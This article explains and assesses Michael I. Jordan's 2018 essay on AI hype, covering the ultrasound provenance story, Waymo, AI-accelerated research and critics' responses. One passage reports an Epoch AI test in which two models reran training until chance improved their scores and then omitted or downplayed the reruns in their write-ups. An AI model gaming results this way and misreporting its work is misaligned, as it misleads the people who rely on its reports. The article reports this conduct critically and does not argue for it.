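# Michael I. Jordan's 2018 Essay "Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet"

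## What happened at the ultrasound scan, and why did Jordan build an essay on it?

"Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet" is an essay by Michael I. Jordan, an American statistician and computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He published it on Medium in April 2018. By mid-May, Wright (2018) had pointed computing researchers to it in *Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the Computing Community Consortium's blog. The Harvard Data Science Review reprinted it with small edits in its first issue, in mid-2019, alongside eleven invited commentaries and Jordan's reply, "Dr. AI or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Economics".

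Jordan argued that public discussion had fastened on human-imitative AI, his name for the aim of building a machine that has human-level intelligence and seems mentally like one of us, and that this aim was overhyped. The harder and more pressing job, he thought, was to work out how to engineer large systems of data, machines and people so that they work safely. (He set two other aims beside the imitation of people: intelligence augmentation, which extends what people can do, and intelligent infrastructure, a web of computation, data and physical things that supports human life.)

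Most of what people called AI in 2018 was machine learning, which uses algorithms to find patterns in data and then make predictions or help with decisions. A bank, for example, can use an algorithm to find which features of past loan applications tended to go with default and produce a formula for scoring new applicants. The formula's accuracy depends on the new applicants resembling the old ones. Near the start of his essay, Jordan tells a story in which an assumption of that kind fails, although the story takes place in a clinic and involves no learning algorithm.

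Jordan was criticising a field he had helped to build. He took his doctorate in cognitive science in 1985 under David Rumelhart, who helped revive neural networks, and later moved towards statistics. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI's Knowledge Problem*, a podcast episode of 30 November 2026, Schrepel discusses two of his best-known contributions. One is the mixture of experts, in which a gating program sets how much to rely on each of several simpler models for a given input, and the other is latent Dirichlet allocation, which identifies the topics in a large collection of documents. In 2016 the journal *Science* called him the most influential computer scientist in the world. He is now 70 and an emeritus professor at Berkeley, and he works full-time in Paris at Inria, the French national institute for computing research, as Cerf reports in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026), an interview for the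 newspaper Libération.

### The scan

In about 2004, Jordan and his pregnant spouse went for an ultrasound scan. A geneticist in the room pointed to some white spots near the heart of the fetus. She explained that these were markers for Down syndrome and raised the risk to 1 in 20. (Down syndrome, or trisomy 21, comes from having three copies of chromosome 21 instead of the usual two.) An amniocentesis would settle the question. In this procedure, a doctor passes a needle into the womb to draw off some of the fluid around the fetus, and a laboratory examines the chromosomes of the cells in it. But the procedure carried a risk of about 1 in 300 of killing the fetus.

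Jordan looked for the source of these numbers and traced the link between the spots and Down syndrome to a statistical study done in the UK a decade earlier. The spots reflect a build-up of calcium, and they did predict the condition in the UK data. But he noticed that the scanner at his spouse's examination had a few hundred more pixels per square inch than the one in the UK study, so it might pick up specks that the older one would have missed. If the extra specks appear mostly in healthy fetuses, they are false positives, test results that indicate a condition that isn't there.

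Jordan went back and told the geneticist that he thought the spots were probably false positives. She replied that this explained why the clinic had begun to see more Down syndrome diagnoses a few years earlier, when the new machine arrived. The couple declined the amniocentesis, and a few months later his spouse gave birth to a healthy girl.

### Provenance

Jordan did not blame the geneticist. She applied a risk figure from published research to an image with spots in it, as the medical system expects clinicians to do. She had no easy way to know which machine the UK team had used, or that it mattered.

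Jordan blamed the way the medical system passes knowledge from researchers to doctors. Researchers measure patients in one place, analyse the results, and publish a number. Years later, doctors elsewhere use that number on other patients with other equipment, and nobody has the job of checking that it still fits. Jordan called what was missing "provenance", a term from database research that covers where data came from, what people inferred from them, and whether those inferences apply to the present case.

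Recording where data came from is mostly bookkeeping. Deciding whether an old inference applies to a new patient is much harder, because someone has to know which differences matter. For example, a difference in pixel count between scanners might matter. Jordan could make this judgment for his own family because he is a statistician. A medical system that serves the whole world can't rely on parents having that expertise, and he wanted one that would make such checks without detailed human attention to every case.

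The UK study was sound for its time, the new scanner was better than the old one, and the geneticist followed the evidence she had. The harm came from how these parts were combined, which is why the anecdote matters to the essay. Jordan still makes the same complaint about newer technology. In Schrepel's episode, he objects that nobody tracks how old or how representative the data behind large language models are (machine-learning systems trained on vast amounts of text to produce fluent language). His later research on a method called prediction-powered inference also bears on when to trust a prediction in a new setting.

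### What a sharper scanner does to the risk

Jordan doesn't say how often each machine showed spots, so the figures below are invented. They were chosen to match the quoted risk of 1 in 20 for the older scanner. In this example, 1,000 of 96,000 pregnancies are affected by Down syndrome and 95,000 are not.

| | Older scanner | Newer scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Affected fetuses with spots | 25% of 1,000 = 250 | 30% of 1,000 = 300 |
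| Unaffected fetuses with spots | 5% of 95,000 = 4,750 | 15% of 95,000 = 14,250 |
| All fetuses with spots | 5,000 | 14,550 |
| Risk of Down syndrome, given spots | 250 in 5,000, or 1 in 20 | 300 in 14,550, or about 1 in 49 |
| Expected losses if every flagged woman has amniocentesis | about 17 | about 49 |

The likelihood ratio, which is the share of affected fetuses with spots divided by the share of unaffected fetuses with spots, falls from 25/5 = 5 on the older scanner to 30/15 = 2 on the newer one. Multiplying the odds before the scan by this ratio gives the odds after spots are seen. The starting odds here are 1 to 95, so spots on the older scanner raise them to 5 to 95 (a 1 in 20 chance), while spots on the newer one raise them only to 2 to 95.

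The newer scanner flags 9,550 more women and finds 50 more affected fetuses. If all those additional women have amniocentesis, about 32 more fetuses will be lost, nearly all of them healthy. A clinic that has bought the new machine but still uses the old risk figure will tell all 14,550 flagged women that their risk is 1 in 20. At that rate, about 728 of the fetuses would be affected, but only 300 are. A clinic that tracked its own amniocentesis results would eventually notice a gap of that size.

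These figures assume a high starting risk, about 1 in 96. *Segmental aneuploidies in fetuses with isolated echogenic intracardiac focus* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that Down syndrome occurs in roughly 1 in 700 to 800 live births. Starting from 1 in 700, even a likelihood ratio of 5 raises the risk only to about 1 in 141. So a quoted risk of 1 in 20 makes most sense for a woman whose risk was already well above average because of her age or an earlier test. Jordan doesn't give either detail.

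### How well the story holds up

The healthy birth provides almost no evidence for Jordan's account. A child without Down syndrome was 95% likely at the quoted risk of 1 in 20 and 98% likely at 1 in 49, so the birth favours his account by a factor of only about 1.03.

The geneticist spoke of a rise in *diagnoses*, which Jordan presents as confirming his suspicion of false positives. But amniocentesis exposes false positives, because the laboratory examines the chromosomes directly. If they are normal, Contemporary OB/GYN's *SMFM Consult Series #57*, a digest of American specialist guidance, advises doctors to report the spots as insignificant with regard to chromosome number. More false spots would therefore mean more frightened women and more procedures with normal results, but not more confirmed cases. The geneticist may have used "diagnoses" loosely, for women with a worrying scan. Or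 confirmed cases may really have risen, because more amniocenteses will also find affected fetuses that doctors would otherwise have recognised only at birth (the table has 50 of those). Either reading is compatible with Jordan's theory about the scanner, but neither proves it.

Jordan writes that a rough calculation convinced him that "many thousands" of people worldwide had received the same diagnosis on the same day, and that babies had died needlessly as a result, but he doesn't show the calculation. About 130 million babies are born each year, or some 360,000 a day. If spots show up in about 5% of fetuses, scanning every pregnancy on Earth would find 18,000 cases a day, and finding 5,000 would require a mid-pregnancy scan for a little over a quarter of pregnant women. If spots show up in 15% of fetuses, scanning about one woman in eleven would be enough. These assumptions are plausible,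 but they only account for fetuses with spots. For all of the women to have received "that diagnosis", their clinics must also have mentioned the spots and attached a similarly outdated risk to them. If 5,000 women a day did hear this and half of them chose amniocentesis, a loss rate of 1 in 300 would mean about eight lost fetuses a day.

Practice varies too much between countries for that last step to be safe. Jones, Battaglia and colleagues (2024) contrast China and Iran, where more of these pregnancies ended in termination, with Wales and Lebanon, where doctors do not respond to the spots with invasive testing and fetal deaths were no more common than usual (*Echogenic intracardiac foci detection and location in the second-trimester ultrasound*). Jordan's "many thousands" is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate of how many people one outdated number could affect.

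### What doctors now make of the white spots

The medical name is echogenic intracardiac focus, meaning a small area inside the fetal heart that looks as bright as bone on ultrasound. Jones and colleagues combined 19 studies and found it in 4.6% of pregnancies, with rates in single studies ranging from 0.5% to 17.8%. (Their printed totals, 15,600 foci among 34,104 women, would give 46%, so the second number has probably lost a digit. The average of the separate studies' rates is 4.5%.) Hurt, Uzun and colleagues reported a rate of 43.7 per 1,000 pregnancies in Wales in *Childhood Outcomes in Children with and without Cardiac Echogenic Foci* (2023). They also followed the children for a median of seven years and found no sign that those with a focus were admitted to hospital more often for heart problems, although there were so few admissions that they could rule out only a strong link.

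The geneticist's figure was plausible for its time. *Significance of an echogenic intracardiac focus in fetuses* (1998) reported on the follow-up of 290 fetuses with a focus, from a mix of high-risk and low-risk pregnancies. Fourteen (4.8%, or about 1 in 21) had an abnormal number of chromosomes. But a rate from such a mixed group averages over women with very different starting risks, and it is too high for most of the low-risk ones.

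Later estimates suggest a weaker link. *Modernizing reporting and communication of isolated echogenic intracardiac foci* (Oyelese, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a likelihood ratio for Down syndrome of about 1.5 to 3 when the focus is the only unusual finding. Even at 3, a woman would need a starting risk of about 1 in 58 for the spots to raise her risk to 1 in 20. Wang and colleagues had amniocentesis results for 1,099 fetuses with an isolated focus, all with mothers under 35, and found one case of Down syndrome. That understates the link, since most of the women had already had a screening test that would have caught other cases. Still, at Jordan's rate of 1 in 300, that many procedures would be expected to cause nearly four losses. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that offering amniocentesis because of an isolated focus causes more fetal losses than it detects cases of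 Down syndrome.

Some specialists knew this when Jordan's spouse had her scan. Wang and colleagues cite a 2004 paper by Coco and colleagues whose title calls the isolated spot "not an indication for amniocentesis in 12,672 unselected patients". Oyelese and colleagues cite a 2000 editorial titled "Obstetrical Sonography: The Best Way to Terrify a Pregnant Woman". This arguably helps Jordan's case more than the pixels do, because the couple were told the risk was 1 in 20 even though better knowledge was already appearing in the journals.

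The evidence about image resolution is only suggestive. Jones and colleagues observe that better imaging has led sonographers to notice subtler findings. Technique certainly matters. In *Fetal intracardiac echogenic foci* (2001), Ranzini, McLean and colleagues studied 89 fetuses with a focus. They saw it in all 89 when they viewed the heart from its tip, but in only 26 when they viewed it from the side. They asked that studies linking the spots to chromosome abnormalities specify which view they used, which amounts to asking for the data's provenance. Sonographers can also mistake other reflections for a focus. For *Echogenic intracardiac focus* (2003), researchers in San Francisco randomly selected 200 pregnancies to see how often ordinary bright reflections in the heart could cause this mistake. In the Welsh study, an expert panel reviewed 702 scans on which sonographers had reported a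 focus and confirmed 615, so about one reported spot in eight did not meet the definition.

None of these researchers compared scanners that differed only in resolution, so Jordan's explanation remains plausible but untested. The old number can also mislead when it is applied to a different population, even on the same machine. This problem is better documented, though Jordan doesn't mention it. Oyelese and colleagues report the spots in 4% to 7% of fetuses with normal chromosomes generally, but in as many as 25% to 30% of fetuses of Asian descent. If a quarter of healthy fetuses in some group have the spots, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 4, even if every affected fetus has them.

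A better test eventually changed practice. Around 2004, doctors screened for Down syndrome using the mother's age and blood tests that missed a good share of cases, and they used the white spots to adjust the result. Since 2011 they have had cell-free DNA screening, which analyses fragments of DNA from the pregnancy that circulate in the mother's blood. Oyelese and colleagues report that it detects more than 99% of cases, and that a low-risk result leaves a risk below 1 in 10,000. Even if a white spot triples that risk, it is still only about 1 in 3,300. Rink, Dugoff and Kuller (2025), in *Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine Consult Series #74*, recommend making the test routinely available to all pregnant patients in the United States.

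In the American guidance *Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine Consult Series #57*, Prabhu, Kuller and Biggio (2021) call an isolated spot a normal variant of no clinical importance if the woman has had a negative screening result, and they advise against amniocentesis for the spot alone. If she has had no screening, they recommend counselling her about the probability of Down syndrome and offering a blood test. Oyelese and colleagues go further and think doctors need not routinely mention the spots if the blood test is low-risk and a detailed scan is otherwise normal, because the news can cause anxiety that outlasts a normal follow-up test. They add that their advice follows US guidance and may not suit other health systems.

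So medicine dealt with this particular problem by making the weak clue mostly irrelevant. Nobody had to build a system that tracks which scanner produced which risk figure, and the general problem remains for the next weak clue.

### A tool tested where it is used

One way around the problem is to test a tool on the patients and in the clinics it is meant for. Researchers did this in a large Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms (breast X-rays) read either by two radiologists, which is the usual procedure, or by radiologists with AI support. Gommers and colleagues reported the results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

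Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and they had no more false positives. Interim results had also shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to the medical news site ecancer in January 2026. In Jordan's story, by contrast, a more sensitive machine came into use and nobody measured its effect on false positives.

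Some of the extra tumours found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more cancers is not a benefit in itself. The number of cancers that doctors diagnose between screenings is more informative, because it includes the ones that screening missed. These cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

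## Would machines that imitate people solve the problems of medicine, transport and commerce?

Jordan argued that a machine with human-level intelligence would not solve many of the problems in medicine, transport and commerce, and that engineers could make progress on them without one. His argument depends on separating three aims, though people in 2018 tended to call all three "AI".

### Three aims, and one machine that serves all of them

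Human-imitative AI is the oldest sense of "artificial intelligence", a term researchers coined in the 1950s for the hope of building machines with human-like intelligence. Jordan associated computer vision, speech recognition, game-playing and robotics with this sense.

Jordan's examples of intelligence augmentation (IA) were search engines, which extend memory and factual knowledge; machine translation, which lets people communicate across languages; and programs that generate sounds and images for artists to work with. He observed that these services mostly matched strings of text and did arithmetic to find patterns people could use, and involved little that resembled thought.

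Jordan's main example of intelligent infrastructure (II) builds on the ultrasound story. He imagined a society-wide medical system in which data would flow between doctors and devices in and around people's bodies. It would draw on DNA, blood tests, the environment, population genetics and published research on treatments. What doctors learned from one group of patients would inform the care of another, and the system would keep track of whether that knowledge was relevant and reliable, much as banks keep track of payments. Such a system could have warned the geneticist that her figure of 1 in 20 came from a different scanner. Jordan expected trouble over privacy, liability and security, but he regarded these as problems to solve.

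Large language models (LLMs) blur the boundaries between imitating people, augmenting their abilities and providing infrastructure. An LLM learns by predicting text that people wrote, so it imitates human language. Someone who uses it to check a contract is augmenting their own abilities. LLMs are also becoming infrastructure, at least for the companies that make them. According to the *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026, these companies use AI agents, which are models that can take a series of actions on a computer, to write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. LLMs have also proved open mathematical conjectures, so augmentation can now involve much more reasoning than it did in 2018.

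The distinction still holds if the three terms name aims rather than kinds of machine. An LLM can imitate a person very well and still be poor infrastructure. For example, its fluency doesn't help a hospital find out which patients a medical claim was based on. Jordan's argument holds as long as achieving one aim doesn't guarantee achieving the others.

In one of the 2019 commentaries, Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, proposed that researchers model human frailties. In finance, that might mean modelling the urge to sell everything after a crash, because an adviser has to anticipate the panic to prevent it. Jordan answered in his rejoinder that this was augmentation. That seems right about the purpose, since the program would exist to help the investor. But it would need a fairly detailed model of a human mind, so research on one aim can help with another despite their separate labels.

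Lo has since said his goal is an AI financial adviser that always puts clients first and considers their emotional needs. According to MIT News's summary of his Wall Street Journal interview, he considers current AI systems unsuited to the job. These systems can already talk like an adviser, so his assessment gives some support to Jordan's view that imitation isn't enough.

### Why a good driver doesn't make a good transport system

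Jordan's central claim was that success at human-imitative AI is "neither sufficient nor necessary" for solving important IA and II problems. He used self-driving cars to show that it is not sufficient. He expected the transport system to resemble air-traffic control more than today's "loosely-coupled, forward-facing, inattentive human drivers". Air-traffic controllers give aircraft their routes, altitudes and spacing, so pilots don't have to guess what other pilots intend. A machine couldn't learn this kind of coordination by copying human drivers, who have no comparable skill. A road version would be far more complex, and Jordan thought it would need huge amounts of data and statistical models that adapt as conditions change.

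Jordan gave no numbers, but a standard example from traffic economics, due to Arthur Pigou, shows why skilled individual drivers may not be enough. Suppose two roads connect a suburb to a city. The wide road always takes 60 minutes, while the narrow road takes 60 minutes if everyone uses it, 30 minutes if half of the drivers do, and so on in proportion. The narrow road is never slower, so every driver who wants to save time takes it, and every trip takes 60 minutes. If a controller sent half of the drivers down each road, the average would fall to 45 minutes and nobody would have a longer trip than before. But each driver on the wide road could save almost half an hour by switching, so maintaining the split would require a toll or a rule. Perfect artificial drivers would also all take the narrow road if each chose the fastest route for its own passenger, and every trip would still take 60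 minutes.

Jordan listed other difficulties of this kind, and commerce has most of them. An online retailer may have plenty of data on a few customers and very little on the rest. Its records are spread across many places, change quickly and contradict each other. Other firms hold some of the missing data and have good commercial reasons not to share it. A machine that thinks like a clever employee would help analyze the data, but it wouldn't give competitors a reason to share theirs.

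### Waymo as a test

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is the best test so far of the self-driving example. By 2026 it was giving roughly half a million rides a week, and according to Waymo's own analyses, its cars are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

Waymo's large gain in safety counts at least partly against Jordan's argument, because it came from replacing the driver while leaving the road system as it was. Waymo's cars share ordinary roads with human drivers, and each car's software determines when to brake, merge or turn, with no central controller assigning it a slot in the traffic.

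The way the cars do this fits Jordan's argument better, because Waymo did not build a copy of a human driver. Its cars scan in all directions at once with lasers, radar and cameras, and compare what they detect with detailed street maps that Waymo made beforehand. When a car's software is uncertain, it can also send a request to remote staff, who advise the car but don't steer it. This reliance on staff caused problems in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but that a spike in requests for confirmation had created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. The backlog formed because many cars, each operating cautiously, needed the same staff at once.

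California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said that Waymo's cars had kept entering construction zones despite corrective measures, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. On 5 November, three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101, the Associated Press reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately holding back traffic. Waymo said the incidents near the Route 101 site involved no collisions or injuries.

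Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where it had been using freeways: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. This was the second freeway halt in California that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The overall crash figures can't show whether the ban was justified, because cars with a good average over all roads could still have a specific weakness on freeways.

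The ban doesn't clearly support either side. Most human drivers understand cones across a lane, or a patrol car weaving to slow everyone down, so a more human-like grasp of the scene might have been enough. But if the people who closed the road had notified the cars in a usable form, as controllers tell pilots about a closed runway, none of the three would have had to work it out. Either fix might work, but only the second is the kind of engineering that Jordan wanted more of.

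Jordan was right that driving more safely than a person takes a good deal more than imitating one. But self-driving cars have got further on their own than his comparison with air-traffic control suggested they would. It is still unclear whether roads will eventually need such a system, because half a million rides a week, or about 70,000 a day, is a tiny fraction of the trips Americans make and far too few to show what happens when most cars drive themselves.

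### The artificial chemist

Supporters of human-imitative AI respond that intelligent people design tolls, closure alerts and medical record systems, so a machine with human-level intelligence could design them too, perhaps better. On this view, building that machine would be the best way to get these systems.

Jordan argued that there was little precedent for solving engineering problems by first imitating people. Civil engineering did not develop through attempts to create an artificial bricklayer, and people who wanted chemical factories did not begin by creating an artificial chemist to work out how to build them. Chemical engineers studied the factories instead. In 1915 the American chemist Arthur D. Little proposed breaking any plant down into standard steps such as distilling, filtering and drying, which he called "unit operations". An engineer who understood those steps could apply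 them to products that the original researchers had never seen.

This is good evidence that human-imitative AI is not necessary. Down syndrome screening is another example, since the blood test that made the white spots mostly irrelevant didn't require a machine that thinks like a geneticist. But Jordan's opponents say that human-imitative AI is the best bet, and the analogy is much weaker evidence against that claim. Nobody in 1915 could have built an artificial chemist, so the history of chemical engineering can't show what a capable one would have contributed.

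Jordan also considered the idea of a machine that would correct human reasoning and scale to problems of any size. He dismissed it as science fiction and no basis for a strategy. In 2018 that was a fair reason not to wait for such a machine. The strength of that reason now depends on how much research AI can do.

### How much research AI can do

The best-studied case is research on AI itself, and the most detailed evidence is in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined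 tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

The figure of two is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses a different finding: METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI without human help.)

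A doubling of progress implies a much larger increase in the researchers' output. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (She works at METR but did not work on the assessment.) Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If only the methods speed up, they have to speed up by more than a factor of two to double the total. Suppose that computing power used to supply a share *s* of the progress, and that methods now improve *m* times as fast. Then

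*s* + (1 − *s*)*m* = 2.

*m* is 2.5 when *s* is one third and 3 when *s* is one half, which matches the range Cotra considers reasonable. She widens this range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

But finding better methods also takes computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power. If computing power stays on its old path, making discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. New ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, which brings her estimate to about 10 times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and a different assumption about the importance of experiments would change it a lot.

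Even a tenfold gain would not fit the idea of an artificial chemist well. AISI reports that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. By Jordan's definitions this is augmentation, in a far stronger form than a search engine. Yet it comes from machines that can write, program and argue somewhat as people do, so work that he regarded as a possible distraction has led to progress in an area where he wanted it.

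*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested what AI can do without people guiding the project. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a complete research problem, which was to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours on a specialised chip and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

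Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method. Judged generously, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Its version also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye corrected for this. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up omitted the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Anyone using such a machine to design a factory would have to check everything it reported.

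Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the human method in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. So the models had trouble both coming up with a good idea and carrying it out. But this was a single problem, and Owen and Bye describe recent progress as "exceptionally fast", with models scoring far better than they would have a year earlier.

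These results are compatible with METR's, because METR estimated how fast a company full of researchers advances with AI's help, while Epoch AI tested what the AI does alone. Work on automatic paper-writing shows a similar gap. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents a system that chose a topic, ran the experiments and wrote a manuscript that passed the first round of peer review at a machine-learning workshop, though the workshop accepts 70% of submissions. When a different group gave research questions to leading AI agents, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

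The artificial chemist is therefore no longer science fiction, but it is not yet reliable. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Researchers can score a new training method within days, but they might need years of patient outcomes to tell whether a medical system like the one Jordan imagined worked.

### Who has to change for the designs to matter

The group whose reviewers rejected the AI-written papers includes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but doubt that AI will transform society at the same speed, because they think its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. They don't rule out AI that automates AI research, although they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended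 ones. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, April 2025) for treating AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet.

Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove these obstacles and people who only point the obstacles out. They want to know whether trials could become faster, for instance through more testing by computer simulation, and what regulators would have to change to allow it.

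The same reasoning applies to Jordan's medical system. Even if an AI could design it in a week, hospitals would still have to share their records, regulators would have to decide who is liable for a wrong warning, and doctors would have to act on the warnings. METR's failure to find a bottleneck at Anthropic is weak evidence about how quickly this could happen, since one company can reorganise its own research far more easily than a country can reorganise its hospitals. A capable machine might also help negotiate those changes, but it would have to persuade people who could refuse.

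Kapoor and colleagues also cite resistance to self-driving cars "despite their being safer than humans" as a case where defending the status quo gets in the way of progress. This criticism may be fair to some of Waymo's opponents, but it is less fair to California's regulators, who left the cars on city streets and took them off freeways only after the cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones.

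## Was human-imitative AI overhyped in 2018, and what has happened since?

Jordan's complaint about hype combined four claims: that "AI" had become a new name for machine learning, that most of the progress under that name came from other fields, that human-level reasoning was still far off, and that talk of it distracted people from more useful work. These claims need separate verdicts. For example, showing that the label is misleading would not tell us how soon machines will reason well.

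### The label

The mathematician John McCarthy coined the phrase "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College the following summer, according to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007). Jordan dated the phrase slightly too late, to the late 1950s. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the historian Stephanie Dick recounts the proposal's premise that people could describe any feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. This is close to what Jordan called human-imitative AI.

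Jordan thought McCarthy had wanted to set his research apart from that of Norbert Wiener, an older mathematician at MIT. Wiener had coined "cybernetics" for the study of how animals and machines control themselves through feedback. His approach had close ties to statistics and control theory, while McCarthy preferred logic. SysCoI's *John McCarthy and the ‘AI’ schism from ‘cybernetics’* (2024) quotes a book review in which McCarthy confirmed the motive. He thought the cyberneticists' concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he didn't want to accept Wiener "as a guru" or argue with him. Jordan enjoyed the irony that Wiener's ideas had since come to dominate under McCarthy's term, "artificial intelligence."

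Early AI was more mixed than this suggests. *Conjoined Twins*, a column by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, notes that McCarthy's proposal included machines that "improve themselves", and that a standard 1963 anthology listed automatic learning and pattern recognition among AI's central topics. Neural networks were prominent until the early 1960s, when researchers who favoured logical symbols sidelined them. Arthur Samuel's 1959 paper on a checkers program, which popularised the term "machine learning", was a landmark of early AI. "Rebranding" is therefore only partly right, since machine learning had been part of AI before the two separated.

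Jordan's account of the 2010s is better supported. Dick observed in 2019 that many machine-learning theorists would not have called their work AI, although companies did. In a later Communications of the ACM column, *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, Haigh argues that researchers revived the name, despite its record of disappointment, because "machine learning" sounds technical, whereas everyone knows artificial intelligence from films. Jordan agrees that the name matters. According to HEC Paris' *Are We All Wrong About AI?*, he told a Paris conference in February 2025 that the debate would be "much more sober" if people had stuck with "machine learning".

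### Where the progress came from

Jordan's best historical example was backpropagation, the method for training neural networks. His former supervisor Rumelhart helped make it famous in the 1980s, but Jordan pointed out that control theorists had worked out the idea in the 1950s and 1960s. He said one early use was to optimise the thrusts of the Apollo spacecraft.

The two problems do have the same mathematics. Suppose a single number *x*ₜ describes a spacecraft's state at step *t*, the pilot chooses an engine setting *u*ₜ, and physics gives the next state as *x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ). Let *J* be the distance by which the craft finally misses its target, and let λₜ be the change in *J* per unit change in *x*ₜ. By the chain rule,

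λₜ = λₜ₊₁ · ∂*f*/∂*x*ₜ  and  d*J*/d*u*ₜ = λₜ₊₁ · ∂*f*/∂*u*ₜ.

An engineer can therefore start at the target, work backwards once, and learn how every engine setting affects the miss. In a neural network, layers replace the time steps, adjustable weights replace the engine settings, and prediction error replaces the miss. Henry Kelley published a method of this kind in *Gradient Theory of Optimal Flight Paths* in 1960, using a solar-sail journey as his example, so Jordan's dating is correct.

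But Rumelhart was a psychologist, and he cared about training networks because he wanted to explain human thought. Although the technique came from engineering, much of the motive for applying it to neural networks came from the study of minds.

Amazon fits Jordan's account better. In *Intelligence is collective, not artificial*, a May 2026 interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, he recalls visiting the company around 2000. It was using machine learning to predict problems such as a ship being delayed in the Indian Ocean and leaving the warehouses short of parts. This didn't require imitating a human logistics expert, and no human could have tracked billions of products.

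Jordan's claim that human-imitative AI was overhyped fits the years since 2018 less well. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which did much to develop LLMs, said early on that they wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. They relied on older statistical methods, as Jordan likes to point out, but people pursuing the aim he called overhyped still produced the field's most important advance.

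### Recycled intelligence

David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, was more dismissive than Jordan in his 2019 commentary. He argued that many AI successes were "recycled intelligence", in which people record how they handle a task and a machine reuses the records to make new decisions. The machine may even score better than the people, since it doesn't get tired or act on impulse. But Donoho denied that this augments human abilities, and he warned that it could give systematically wrong answers. His example was the spellchecker, which for a careful speller is as likely to introduce a memorable error as to fix one (related in Conversable Economist's *Is AI Just Recycled Intelligence, Which Needs Economics to Help It Along?*, 2019).

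Jordan replied in his rejoinder that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, had learned by trial and error instead. This was only partly true of the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, because it first trained on records of human games. AlphaGo Zero, a successor from 2017, is a much better counterexample. It started with only the rules, learned by playing against itself, and then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

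LLMs fall between the two. They first learn to predict human writing, which is recycling on an enormous scale, and developers then reward them for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. Jordan now sounds closer to Donoho than he did in 2019. In the May interview, he said the builders of these systems repackage "human cleverness". That fairly describes a chatbot that explains tax law, but it doesn't explain how a model could prove a theorem that no human had managed to prove.

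### The problems Jordan called unsolved

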